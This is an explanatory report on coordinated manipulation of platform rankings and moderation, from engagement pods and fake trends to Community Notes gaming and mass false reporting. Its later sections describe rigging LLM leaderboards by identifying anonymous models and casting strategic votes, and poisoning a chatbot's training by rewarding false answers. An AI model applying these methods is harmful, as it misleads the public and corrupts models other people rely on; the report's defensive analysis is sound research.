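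*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. The trial used a browser extension to reorder posts and ran for six months around the 2024 American election, with 9,386 desktop users, including a control group. The alternatives reduced daily use by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by about 19 seconds on X. The study concludes that such rankings can reduce polarization without necessarily reducing engagement, although it found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence. Parties and publishers had no reason to write differently for so few readers, so the trial can't show what they would post if a platform adopted one of these rankings for everyone.

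### Trading likes

Groups can also supply the engagement themselves. Many advertisers pay Instagram influencers based on the engagement on their past posts. Some influencers therefore join pods, groups whose members like and comment on one another's posts.

*Influencer Cartels* (Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar, 2024) examines nine pods that operated through Telegram chat rooms. Before submitting a post, a member had to like and comment on at least the last five posts from others, and software enforced the rule. The comments raise a post's engagement directly. They can also lead Instagram to rank the post higher and show it to the commenters' followers.

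To estimate how much pod engagement is worth to an advertiser, Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar used the hashtags in users' posts to measure how similar commenters' interests were to those of the post's author. They assumed that a random user's attention is worth nothing and that value rises in proportion to similarity. In one comparison, ordinary commenters scored 0.574, commenters from pods open to any subject scored 0.516, and randomly chosen users scored 0.503, so the pod commenters were only 18% of the way from random users to ordinary commenters. Across all the comparisons, engagement from these general pods was worth 3–18% as much as ordinary engagement, while engagement from pods restricted to a topic such as fitness or travel was worth 60–85% as much.

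Topic pods might even do some good. A pod of vegan cooks could overcome free-riding, because members must comment on one another's work, and it could bring recipes to more people who want them. A general pod, by contrast, mostly sends posts to the wrong audience.

Weerasinghe, Flanigan and colleagues (2020), in *The Pod People*, collected 1.8 million posts that 111,455 Instagram accounts had submitted to 432 pods. They found that interaction at least doubled for 70% of users, as reported in InfoDOCKET's *Social Media Manipulation* (2020). The study was not a randomized experiment, so some of the increase may have come from people joining pods when they were also putting more work into their accounts.

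Pods are hard to detect because real people write the comments by hand. Weerasinghe and colleagues trained a classifier on the timing, number and wording of comments, including generic praise such as "great shot". It caught 87% of posts from pods that trade both likes and comments, but also flagged 14% of other posts. If 1% of posts came from such pods, it would flag 87 pod posts and 1,386 others in every 10,000, so only about 6% of the flagged posts would come from pods. The other posts in the test had engagement levels unusually similar to those of the pod posts, so the classifier might wrongly flag ordinary posts less often. Even so, a platform could more safely use it to discount suspicious comments than to close accounts.

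Facebook removed ten pods from its own site in 2018, but it can't close groups on Telegram. A 2024 US rule bans buying and selling fake followers and views, but according to Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar, it does not directly cover pods, whose members trade engagement instead of paying for it.

### Fake trends

Twitter's list of trending topics was an attractive target because it turned a short burst of posts into national attention. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) describes how operators in Turkey exploited the list through astroturfing, which means faking a grassroots movement. Many accounts posted the same slogan, surrounded by random dictionary words, at almost the same moment and deleted the posts within minutes. Twitter refreshed its list every five minutes without checking whether the posts it had counted still existed. In 71% of cases, all the operators'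 posts were gone before the slogan appeared on the list.

Deleting the posts also kept other users from reporting them and hid them from the accounts' owners, many of whom were real people whose accounts the operators had partly taken over. The researchers confirmed the method by signing up their own account for a free-follower scheme. The account then posted and deleted 563 tweets in six months.

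Elmas and colleagues found 19,485 slogans that 108,682 accounts had promoted in this way between June 2015 and September 2019. In the summer of 2019, these slogans made up at least 47% of the top five daily trends in Turkey and about 20% of the top ten worldwide. An estimated 95% of attacks succeeded, though the method may have missed small failed attacks. The operators sold trends to customers, and betting sites were among the biggest. One network promoted 80 slogans for the governing party and 80 for the main opposition.

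In 2018, operators pushed a hashtag meaning "Syrians get out" onto the list, and several academic studies wrongly attributed it to the Turkish public.

The obvious fix was to count only posts that still existed. Operators would then have had to leave their posts up, where account owners could notice them and other users could report them. The researchers alerted Twitter in July 2019 and again in June 2020. Twitter acknowledged the attacks, but the attacks were still going on in February 2021. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) notes that operators used the same accounts for many attacks, which makes the accounts easier to identify in bulk.

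Campaigners in India got similar results with volunteers. For *Trend Alert* (2021), Jakesch, Garimella and colleagues joined 664 WhatsApp groups that supported the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) around the 2019 election. They found 75 campaigns in which organizers announced a hashtag and a starting time, and linked to a document of about sixty ready-made tweets. In one campaign that began at 9 a.m., 68 people had posted almost 500 of these tweets by 9:05. By 9:30 the hashtag had 4,800 tweets and was trending across India, where it continued to trend for eight hours.

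Of the 75 hashtags, 69 trended nationwide, although an average of only 141 people per campaign copied the prepared tweets. Others retweeted them or wrote their own, and most hashtags reached the trending list after about 5,000 tweets in half an hour. Other media picked up 32 of the campaigns. The researchers looked for more hashtags with the same participants and unusually repetitive wording, and estimated that organizers had manipulated between 624 and 1,131 in all. That test would miss a campaign that used a language model to reword each tweet.

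In 42 of the campaigns, supporters could also post the prepared tweets through the prime minister's official app, which links the party to the operation. The researchers found variations of the method in groups supporting the rival Congress party, too.

A technical fix like the one for Turkey would not stop these campaigns, because the posts were real and stayed up. Most participants joined only one or two campaigns, and Jakesch and colleagues found no sign that anyone paid them, so they probably meant what they posted. Readers of the list could still mistake a scheduled campaign for a spontaneous surge of interest. Twitter's rules banned coordinating "artificial engagement or amplification" but allowed people to coordinate in support of a cause, and the campaigns arguably did both. In the United States, Twitter suspended the accounts of workers whom Michael Bloomberg's presidential campaign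 had hired to post its messages. As of August 2020, Jakesch and colleagues had seen no significant action against the Indian volunteers.

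## Coordinated voting and the manufacture of agreement

Many sites rank content by counting votes, which are even easier to supply than posts because each takes one click. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) reports that only about 10% of users on vote-based social media vote, so these users decide what the other 90% see. If 10,000 of a site's 100,000 daily visitors each cast ten votes, spread over 500 posts, the average post gets 200 votes. A group of 400 people would make up only 0.4% of the visitors, but it could triple the count on an average post if each member voted for it once.

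### Reddit's front page

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* considered most vote brigading easy to detect and stop. Events on Reddit in 2016 suggest that detection wasn't the main difficulty. Members of Reddit's communities, called subreddits, vote posts up or down, and a list called r/all shows the most popular posts from across the site. After the mass shooting in Orlando on 12 June, the moderators of r/news deleted many posts about it. Posts from r/The_Donald, a community of Donald Trump's supporters, took their place on r/all.

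One moderator estimated that r/The_Donald had at times supplied 30–40% of r/all, according to a Gizmodo investigation republished by Kotaku Australia. Its members shared links to posts in an outside chat room and wrote titles that hinted at the need for votes. Reddit's rules banned asking for votes, but a spokesperson admitted that users largely ignored the rule and that the company rarely enforced it.

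Within days of the shooting, Reddit changed the ranking so that the more often a community appeared in r/all, the lower its other posts ranked. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, said Reddit had planned the change for some time but that r/The_Donald's behaviour "hastened its deployment", as ATTN:'s *Reddit Attempts to Stop the Trump Meme Brigade* (2016) reported.

A discount of this kind limits one large community but not a subject spread over many small ones. If each further post from a community scored 80% of the one before, five equally popular posts from one subreddit would score 100, 80, 64, 51 and 41, while five from different subreddits would each score 100. The Society Pages' *meet the new algorithm same as the old algorithm* (2016) counted 12 pornographic posts and only 3 news posts in the top 100 one morning that summer. It attributed this to pornography coming from many subreddits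 and news from a few large ones. Without a matching count from before the change, the size of the effect is unknown. Users also complained that the list now changed too slowly.

The discount also did little against a single very popular post. Soon after the change, a post from r/The_Donald mocking Reddit's staff got more than 8,200 upvotes in two hours and reached r/all.

In November 2016 Reddit barred r/The_Donald's "stickied" posts from r/all. Moderators can sticky a post to keep it at the top of their community's page. Huffman accused r/The_Donald of using the feature to "circumvent organic voting", in a statement quoted by Gizmodo Australia. The rule applied only to r/The_Donald, whereas the June discount had also held back news. Members of r/The_Donald complained that Reddit was singling them out, and they had long accused it of political censorship, according to the Daily Herald's *Behind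 Reddit's crackdown on pro-Trump board, 'most toxic users'*.

Reddit later decided to stop showing new users r/popular, a similar site-wide list. Reddit's *Beyond the Front Page of the Internet* concedes that the list reflects what the most active users like, which is "not the same thing" as what is popular. When personal feeds replace a shared list, organized groups no longer have a single front page to take over.

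### Counting agreement across camps

Bridging means ranking by agreement among people who usually disagree, instead of by the number of votes. Its largest use is in Community Notes, X's system for adding corrections to misleading posts. Volunteers write notes, other volunteers rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X shows a note to the public only if raters who usually disagree support it. Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025) confirms that Meta first built its own version on X's algorithm. TikTok and Google have similar systems.

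X's algorithm predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n*, on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), as

*r*(*u*, *n*) = μ + *i*(*u*) + *i*(*n*) + *f*(*u*) × *f*(*n*)

Here μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, and *i*(*u*), the user intercept, is how much more generous the user is than average. The user factor *f*(*u*) and the note factor *f*(*n*) place the user and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which usually corresponds to left and right in politics. If both factors have the same sign, their product raises the predicted rating. The note intercept *i*(*n*) is the support that remains after the formula accounts for generosity and shared viewpoint. A note generally needs an intercept above 0.40 to be published.

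The algorithm infers each rater's camp solely from the ratings, by finding the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty on large values. Scoring a note then amounts to plotting its ratings against the raters' factors and drawing the best-fitting straight line. The slope of the line is the note factor, and its height at zero, midway between the camps, is the note intercept.

Suppose raters have factors of either −0.5 or +0.5, and μ and every user intercept are 0.17. Two notes each get 100 ratings, 90 of them "helpful". Without the penalties, the notes would score as follows.

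| | Helpful ratings from the −0.5 camp | Helpful ratings from the +0.5 camp | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided note | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 0.16 |
| Bridging note | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 0.56 |

A simple vote would rank the notes equally, but only the second would be published. Another thousand supporters from the first camp wouldn't help the one-sided note, because the line already passes through that camp's unanimous support.

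The same property leaves many divisive posts uncorrected. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) attribute this problem to the system's design in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, which analysed 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings using data on political positions in 13 countries. A group that spreads a divisive falsehood may therefore not need to manipulate anything if its supporters sincerely find the corrections unhelpful.

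### Agreement between accounts that only seem opposed

A group whose accounts all appear to share one viewpoint can't pass the bridging test, but it can try to make them appear to hold opposing views. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Stanford University and X's Community Notes team, examined this weakness. The Community Notes algorithm infers a user's viewpoint entirely from past ratings. If a group gives its accounts different rating histories, the algorithm will place them in opposing camps and count their support for the same note as agreement between those camps.

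The researchers tested this on a copy of X's public data from January 2025. They added 100 simulated accounts that each rated 100 existing notes. The accounts ended up with factors ranging from −0.4 to 0.4. For notes less than two weeks old, the researchers estimated how many further ratings would lift the intercept above 0.40. The table gives the share of notes for which fewer than ten would be enough.

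| Notes with an intercept below | Raters between −0.4 and 0.4 | Raters between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (bottom quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (bottom half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (publication threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure, that up to 10.7% of notes below the median could be lifted this way, assumes raters as extreme as any on the real platform. The figure falls to 7.0% when raters are limited to positions that the simulated accounts reached. Notes close to the threshold were much easier to lift, and no note with an intercept below −0.05 could be lifted with so few ratings.

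The analysis also showed that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. Suppose ten raters have factors close to −0.5 (half at −0.6 and half at −0.4), and 60% of each half find a note helpful. The best-fitting line is flat, with an intercept of 0.26. If a rater at −1 then marks the note as not helpful, the line has to drop on the left to fit this rating, so it tilts upwards to the right, which raises the intercept to 0.66. The algorithm in effect extrapolates that people further to the right like the note, although none of them has rated it. The penalties make the jump much smaller in the real system, and Selvam and colleagues expect that a "not helpful" vote will rarely be the best way to raise a note's score.

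### What it costs to lift a note

Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of lifting one note as

*C* = *c*ₘ + *n*ᵥ × *n*ₐ × *c*ₐ + *n*ᵥ × *c*ᵥ

where *c*ₘ is the cost of training a model to predict how the algorithm will place notes, *n*ᵥ is the number of ratings needed, *n*ₐ is the number of accounts needed per rating that counts, *c*ₐ is the cost of an account, and *c*ᵥ is the cost of casting a rating. The model costs almost nothing, because X publishes its code and data. An account needs a verified phone number, which costs about $3 a month, and ten seconds of work at California's minimum wage comes to about $0.05. With ten ratings and one account for each, the total is 0 + 10 × 1 × $3 + 10 × $0.05 = $30.50.

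That estimate is probably too low for a first attempt. Accounts must be six months old before they can rate notes, so a group that had to pay for phone service throughout would spend $180 on it instead of $30. The formula also leaves out the ratings that establish each account's history. At 100 ratings per account, as in the simulation, these would add $50. But the group could spread both costs over many notes by reusing the accounts.

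Phone numbers account for most of the estimated cost, so the most effective defence is to make the group need more accounts. Suppose only a random 1% of eligible users, drawn afresh for each note, could affect its score. The group would then need about 1,000 accounts to get ten ratings counted, which would raise the cost of phone numbers from $30 to $3,000. Raising the 0.40 threshold would also make manipulation harder, but unlike sampling, it would burden honest contributors by holding back good notes.

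X has deployed a version that still lets contributors rate any note. It separately recalculates each note's score using only the ratings X solicited, and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. A group can't choose which notes X asks its members to rate. The hundredfold figure is an illustration based on a 1% sample, so it doesn't measure how well X's filter works.

The simulated manipulation targeted only the core formula, but X has other safeguards. It looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in suspicious ways, which makes reusing accounts riskier. It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. A third safeguard requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side, but accounts posing as opposing camps would provide those anyway.

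The simulation also held everyone else's ratings fixed, but on the live site a newly published note attracts more ratings and may lose its status. Nobody tried the method on the live system. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, so they know the defences well but also have an interest in showing that the system is sound.

### Voting helpful notes down

Groups can also vote against corrections that embarrass them. Selvam and colleagues found that a few ratings could push many published notes back below the threshold. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines what it would take to disable the whole system. The researchers ran X's published algorithm on 20,000 simulated notes and 10,750 simulated raters, some of whom deliberately marked down notes they recognized as helpful.

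When about 12% of raters did this consistently, every published note was unhelpful. The saboteurs didn't have to coordinate. X's algorithm discards raters who often disagree with the final outcome, which worked well while saboteurs were rare. Above about 12%, they changed the outcomes, so the algorithm no longer discarded them. Truong and colleagues also found that a coordinated minority could suppress helpful notes from one side only.

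Twelve percent is a lot of people on a large platform, so this is a less realistic threat than an attack on a single note. But the algorithm also performed poorly with honest raters. When the number of ratings per note matched the real data, it held back more than 40% of helpful notes under every condition tested.

As software writes more notes, there may be fewer ratings per note. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026, or 7.4% of the total. X published 18.0% of these, compared with 8.9% of notes written by people. Most notes of both kinds never got enough ratings, so whoever supplies ratings has considerable influence over which notes X publishes.

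### Leaderboards for language models

On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, users type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed language models, and vote for the better one. The site then reveals the names and adds the vote to a public ranking, which affects companies' publicity, funding and sales. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which each language model has a strength ξ and the chance that people prefer *A* to *B* is

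*P*(*A* beats *B*) = e^ξ(*A*) / (e^ξ(*A*) + e^ξ(*B*))

Voting-based leaderboards hide the models' names, which is meant to stop people from voting for a favourite regardless of its answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) that simple statistics on word use can identify a chosen model with more than 95% accuracy. In simulations based on past votes, moving a high-ranked model by one place usually took fewer than a thousand votes. Lifting the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes, but casting them required 206,000 prompts because the site picks models at random and the target rarely came up.

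Attackers can also raise a model's rank by voting on other models, since its rank depends on how its rivals do. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that a few hundred such votes were enough to improve a model's rank. *InterPol* (2026), which identified models despite newer defences, found that taking a model from fifth to first required 45,800 prompts, or 22,200 when attackers also voted against higher-ranked rivals.

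*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to the Borda count, a voting method in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. Earlier work had shown that fitting a Bradley–Terry model implicitly ranks candidates the same way. Suppose 60 of 100 voters prefer model B to model A, so B leads by 60 points to 40. A's developer then enters model C, a slightly worse copy of A. The 60 voters now rank the models B, A, C, and the other 40 rank them A, C, B, which puts A ahead of B by 140 points to 120.

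| | Borda count without C | Borda count with C | Harmonic count with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | **140** | 70 |
| Model B | **60** | 120 | **73** |

Under the Borda count, A overtakes B even though no voter has changed their preference between them. The harmonic count gives a candidate 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second and 1/3 for a third, so low rankings matter less and B stays ahead. Kiribati has used the Borda count in national elections, and Nauru has used the harmonic count. Fleisig and colleagues cite research that found strategic voting and nomination in both countries but judged them far less effective in Nauru.

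The researchers tested three strategies on about 100,000 past votes covering 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 strategic votes raised some models by up to 20 places. Entering up to ten copies of a well-chosen model raised some by up to 15 places, and adding votes on prompts that suited the target model did the same. One model rose from 33rd to 18th when the added prompts were all in Hungarian. Choosing prompts is especially hard to police because every vote can be sincere.

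Combining extra models with chosen prompts moved one model up 45 places, but only nine models rose by more than ten. Rankings can be fragile even when nobody is cheating. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) found that in seven datasets, fewer than 1% of comparisons could substantially change the results.

These results come from simulations on past data. Fleisig and colleagues found that the effort needed grows roughly in line with the number of votes. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so adding 10% more would take 500,000 votes instead of 10,000. Chatbot Arena's developers, who worked with Huang and colleagues on defences, knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking as of January 2025.

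Huang and colleagues estimate that attacking an undefended site costs about $440, nearly all of it for building the tool that identifies models. Logins and limits on votes per account raise that cost, much as phone verification does for Community Notes. The site can also look for accounts whose votes differ from most people's, but a careful manipulator will vote in line with the public ranking whenever the target model isn't involved. To catch this, Huang and colleagues propose publishing slightly altered scores, so that anyone who copies them also copies the errors. Reddit once similarly displayed false counts of upvotes and downvotes, which *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015) calls vote fuzzing. Larger alterations make manipulators easier to catch but make the ranking less accurate for everyone else.

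Fleisig and colleagues suggest giving each group of similar prompts equal weight, so that a large number of Hungarian prompts can't dominate. They also tested a harmonic version of the Bradley–Terry model. With it, the largest gain from entering extra models was 8 places, down from 15, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

### Votes that train a model

Developers also train chatbots on users' reactions to their answers, so votes can change what a model tells everyone. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single user with no special access could do this using only prompts and upvotes or downvotes. A model's answers vary, so some will sometimes be false, and a user who rewards only the false ones teaches the model to repeat them. The researchers used this method to teach a model invented facts and false financial news, and to make it write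 less secure code.

Limiting each user's influence wouldn't stop a group, because its members could divide the votes among themselves. Obscure subjects are probably the most vulnerable to coordinated voting, because few other users vote on them.

Honest feedback is unreliable too. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found it a noisy guide for training and cites a case in which a user praised a model for a harmful answer it should have refused to give. Developers still have a reason to collect it, since *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that it contains information models can't find by themselves. Asking randomly chosen users about randomly chosen answers would stop a group from picking its targets, much as X's filter does. But it would also ignore people who report an error because they happen to know the subject, and their feedback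 may be the most useful.

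## Reporting tools and new rules used as weapons

Unlike a vote, which can push a post down a list, a complaint can get the post removed, sometimes along with its author's account. Platforms rely on complaints because classifiers miss many violations and moderators often can't recognize one without the victim's help. For example, moderators can't tell from a photograph whether the person in it agreed to its publication. They have to rely on the complainant's word, so harassers can also use a rule that lets harassed people get posts removed.

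### Twitter's private media rule

Twitter already banned users from publishing other people's home addresses and private phone numbers. On 30 November 2021 it extended the ban to photographs and videos of private individuals posted without their permission, even if the post was not otherwise abusive. Chambers (2021) reports in *Twitter's new privacy policy was abused in predictable ways, experts say* that one reason for the change was that Twitter had no rule allowing it to act when a widely shared photo of a rape victim revealed the victim's identity.

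Cardinal News' *Updated Twitter Policy Targets Shared Images of Private Individuals* reprinted Twitter's announcement. Under the policy, only the person pictured or an authorized representative could complain, and Twitter could make exceptions for public figures, newsworthy events and posts in the public interest.

Twitter began enforcing the rule the same day, and critics almost immediately warned that it could be misused. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, objected that "most anyone can lodge a complaint against anyone", according to Michigan Public's *Twitter photo-removal policy aimed at improving privacy sparks concerns over misuse* (2021). Columbia Journalism Review's *Twitter’s new privacy policy could clash with journalism* (2021) reports that on 1 December the anti-fascist activist Chad Loder predicted that right-wing groups would use the rule as they had used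 false copyright claims.

That Wednesday, investigators at Human Rights First (2021) found that leaders of an American neo-Nazi party had already listed 48 accounts of journalists, anti-racist activists and researchers, and told followers to send Twitter large numbers of complaints about them. The same day, Twitter locked out Sean Beckner-Carmitchel, a Los Angeles videographer, over two tweets with videos of small protests from the previous January and March. He deleted one tweet, which could not be recovered, and appealed over the other, which Twitter restored.

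*Right-wing activists are openly 'weaponizing' Twitter's new private media policy* (Fung, 2021) describes another target list, posted on the messaging app Telegram, which had more than 19,000 views. On Thursday Twitter restored one of Loder's tweets after an appeal, then locked the account again that day over a new complaint about the same tweet. On Friday 3 December the company admitted that it had received many "coordinated and malicious reports" and that its staff had made several errors. It corrected them and began an internal review, but Techdirt's *Twitter Admits It Messed Up In Suspending Accounts Under Its New Policy* noted that the company did not appear to be withdrawing the rule.

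Twitter's written safeguards should have stopped much of this. A user of the social network Gab boasted of filing more than 50 complaints in a day, but probably did not appear in all those posts or represent everyone who did. Twitter also locked out Samuel Braslow, a newspaper reporter, over a video of a public protest that television stations had broadcast. The company would not tell CNN how it reviewed the complaints or tell ABC how many it received, so nobody outside Twitter can calculate its error rate.

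Applying the rule to old posts made the campaign easier, because complainants could search years of tweets posted before the rule existed. Limiting the rule to new posts would have protected the people who wrote those tweets, but it would not have helped anyone whose picture was already circulating.

### How volume becomes removal

Suppose a platform's moderators can check 1,000 reports a day and usually receive 900. A group of 400 people then files 20,000 false reports, 50 each. The moderators have time for only 100 extra reports a day, so they need 200 days to clear the backlog. To protect users in the meantime, the platform automatically hides any post that reaches a certain number of reports. If 3,000 people see a genuine threat and one in a hundred reports it, the threat receives 30 reports.

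| Reports needed to hide a post | Innocent posts the group can hide | Does the platform hide the threat? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | Yes |
| 100 | 200 | No |
| 400 | 50 | No |
| 500 | 0 | No |

Any reporting threshold low enough to catch the threat lets the group hide at least 666 innocent posts. If each member can report a post once, only a threshold above 400 reports prevents the group from hiding any posts.

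Filing more false reports improves a group's chances even if a moderator checks every one. If moderators wrongly uphold 5% of false reports and decide each one independently, 20 reports about one person's posts have a 64% chance of getting at least one post removed. With 50 reports, the chance is 92%. A group can also get a second decision about the same post, as Loder's tweet shows.

The groups that Meta has caught mass reporting evidently expected a large number of reports to work. The Vietnamese network it removed in 2021 filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against its targets, according to Gleicher. Another network, which Facebook suspended in Pakistan in August 2020, used a browser extension to report accounts in bulk, according to Stanford's *The New Copyright Trolls*.

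*Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Agranovich and colleagues, 2022) describes a network of about 2,800 accounts, groups and pages in Indonesia. Its members falsely accused people, mostly in the Wahhabi Muslim community, of violations such as hate speech and terrorism. Some created fake accounts in a real person's name and used them to report that person for impersonation. Nimmo and colleagues don't say how many targets lost posts or accounts, so it is unclear how well the method worked.

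Brigading can get posts taken down without any decision by the platform. In the same quarter of 2022, Meta removed about 300 accounts in India whose operators had organized floods of hostile comments against activists, comedians and actors over posts they considered offensive to Hindus. Some targets hid or deleted their own posts, and the group celebrated a "successful raid". Better checks on complaints would not have helped these targets, because they took the posts down themselves.

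### Copyright complaints

A few copyright complaints can get an account closed. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a platform avoids liability for material its users copy if it promptly removes the material after a valid complaint. It therefore has a legal reason to remove material before checking whether the complaint is justified. The accused user can file a counter-notice, but it must include the user's name and address, which the complainant can see.

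On 2 December 2021, Twitter announced that it had suspended 268 accounts that supported Tanzania's government. The operators had copied activists' tweets to websites, backdated the copies to look like the originals, and complained to Twitter that the activists were infringing copyright. At least one target relied on anonymity for safety and so couldn't easily respond. Twitter suspended at least two of the targets but later reinstated both. Stanford reports that the digital-rights group Access Now had observed the false complaints in October 2020, more than a year before the announcement.

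By 2026 people were selling false complaints as a service. *‘I terminated this channel’* (2026), an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), describes how YouTube removed the channel of Monitori, a Georgian news outlet, after complaints about three videos. A reporter posing as a client contacted one complainant, who said his agency charged $3,000 to $5,000 for a takedown. When she revealed who she was, he offered to withdraw the complaints for $380 per video. YouTube restored the channel. Days after the YouTube removal, Facebook took down Monitori's page over another false claim, then restored it after Monitori objected.

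In August 2026, Meta blocked the Instagram page of Abzas Media, an Azerbaijani outlet in exile, after four complaints in four days claimed ownership of its content. According to Az-Netwatch, Meta's automated systems accepted complaints against several exiled Azerbaijani outlets, removed the posts and deactivated accounts that accumulated enough strikes. Several of the complaints against Abzas used different names but came from the same email address. The links offered as proof of ownership led to other publishers, none of which had complained. Meta could have discovered this by following the links. The outlets couldn't establish who was behind the complaints. Losing the pages hurt them badly because Azerbaijan blocks their websites.

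Attackers can sometimes get accounts suspended without filing complaints. In Serbia, they sent floods of fake followers to the Instagram accounts of independent media, and Instagram's automatic defences suspended some of the accounts. Global Voices' *Similar type of bot attacks target Instagram profiles of Serbian student movement* (2025) reports such attacks in Serbia and North Macedonia in November 2025, and ARTICLE 19's *Serbia* repeats a count of at least 12 more between 8 and 30 January 2026. SHARE Foundation's *Instagram sabotage* reports that Instagram suspended about twenty accounts in mid-January and soon restored them, after activists alerted international partners. Site owners had feared the same kind of sabotage when Google penalized bad links.

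An account can be wrongly suspended without anyone having attacked it. Dozens of Instagram accounts connected with protests in Albania disappeared or were restricted around the beginning of September 2026. Meta admitted on 4 September that it had removed some accounts incorrectly, but SafeJournalists Network's *Meta must urgently clarify recent restrictions affecting media and public-interest accounts* notes that Meta didn't say how many or why. Meta's software may simply have made mistakes, as it did with the bans Constantin (2026) described in July in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*.

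### When a few users' feedback changes everyone's feed

Some systems use negative feedback to protect all users, which lets a group affect people it doesn't know. De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026), in *With a Little Help From My Friends*, studied a recommender that uses the "Not Interested" button to limit unwanted videos. Pressing the button doesn't accuse anyone of breaking a rule. The system predicts how likely each user is to flag each video and leaves out videos above a cutoff. It replaces them with videos the user has already watched without flagging.

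The system uses one cutoff for everyone. It chooses the cutoff from a sample of users' feedback, so that the average share of unwanted videos stays below a target, α. Suppose that *K* of the *Q* people in the sample are working together, and that they flag a share *r* of the videos recommended to them. De Toni and colleagues prove that the expected share of unwanted videos for everyone else is then at most

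max{0, α − *r* × *K*/(*Q* + 1)}

If the target is 2%, and 1% of the sample flags everything, the limit for other users falls to about 1%. Those other users see fewer unwanted videos but also miss many they would have liked.

The researchers simulated this with data from Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. About 40 users, or 1% of the sample, could reduce the quality of other users' recommendations by up to 20% while flagging no more than 1% of the videos they saw. (Quality here means nDCG, which is higher when relevant videos appear nearer the top.) When a group of the same size flagged 10% of the videos they saw, up to 80% of other users' recommendations were repeats.

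These are worst cases, in which the group knows the system's hidden risk scores and flags the videos rated safest. In one comparison, a group of 0.2% that flagged a tenth of its videos reduced quality by about 10% when it knew the scores, but by about 2% when it chose videos by their number of likes.

In the simulation, the group couldn't suppress a chosen subject. Flagging videos with a particular tag reduced that tag's visibility no more than flagging the same number of random videos, because the cutoff depends on how many videos people flag, not on their subject. But the simulation kept the underlying ranking model fixed. A subject might be easier to suppress on a platform that also trained its ranking model on these flags.

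De Toni and colleagues propose giving each user a separate cutoff based only on that user's feedback. Against the strongest strategy, this raised nDCG by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and cut repeats by about 99%, while still meeting the target for unwanted videos. Separate cutoffs would also stop honest people who flag a lot of videos from changing everyone's feed. New users have no feedback, so the researchers suggest starting them with a preset cutoff or borrowing one from similar users, though borrowing would again let some people's flags affect other people's feeds. All these results come from simulations, and the researchers recommend a trial with real users.

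Hiding a post only from the person who reported it doesn't work for threats or stolen private pictures. A threat would still be visible to everyone who might act on it.

### What the remedies cost victims

Suppose a platform weights reports by the reporter's past accuracy, so that a report from someone with a good record counts as 1 and a report from a newcomer counts as 0.1. If the 400 people in the earlier example are all newcomers, they can hide 100 innocent posts instead of 1,000 at a threshold of 20. But if the 30 people who report the genuine threat are also newcomers, their reports add up to only 3 and the threat stays up. People who have never been harassed will usually have no record. Others may have a poor record because moderators wrongly rejected their earlier reports.

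DRF's *Board to Review for First Time Meta Approach to Disabling Accounts* (2026) says that platforms often give low priority to old abusive posts that resurface, even when trusted partners report them. It argues that these posts can revive campaigns against women journalists, politicians and activists, and that people who report abuse on their own probably face greater barriers.

**Counting related reports once.** Platforms can group reports by post with almost no harm to victims. If the group in the example spreads its 20,000 reports over 1,000 posts, moderators have only 1,000 extra decisions and can clear the backlog in 10 days instead of 200. A platform can also treat all 400 accounts as one source, so that none of the posts reaches the threshold. The Azerbaijani outlets want Meta to look for linked accounts by investigating reused identities and email addresses. But a woman who asks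 twenty friends to report a threat also produces a burst of related reports, so sending such bursts to a moderator is safer than discarding them.

Reviewing reports before removing posts helps only if moderators have the time and information to do it well. Twitter had promised to review private media before acting, and it still made mistakes. Review also leaves harmful posts up while victims wait. A picture that identifies a rape victim can do its damage within hours, whereas a few days' delay in removing a news clip usually does a copyright owner little harm. Platforms could therefore hide the picture as soon as someone reports it but check the copyright claim before removing the clip, as far as the law allows.

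Asking complainants to prove their identity would have made Twitter's rule harder to abuse, but victims would have had to send documents to a company they might not trust. Attackers can also misuse identity documents. In 2022, according to Az-Netwatch, someone sent Facebook the identity document of Mehman Huseynov, an Azerbaijani activist, and claimed to be the real owner of a page he ran. After more complaints like this, Facebook blocked all his accounts.

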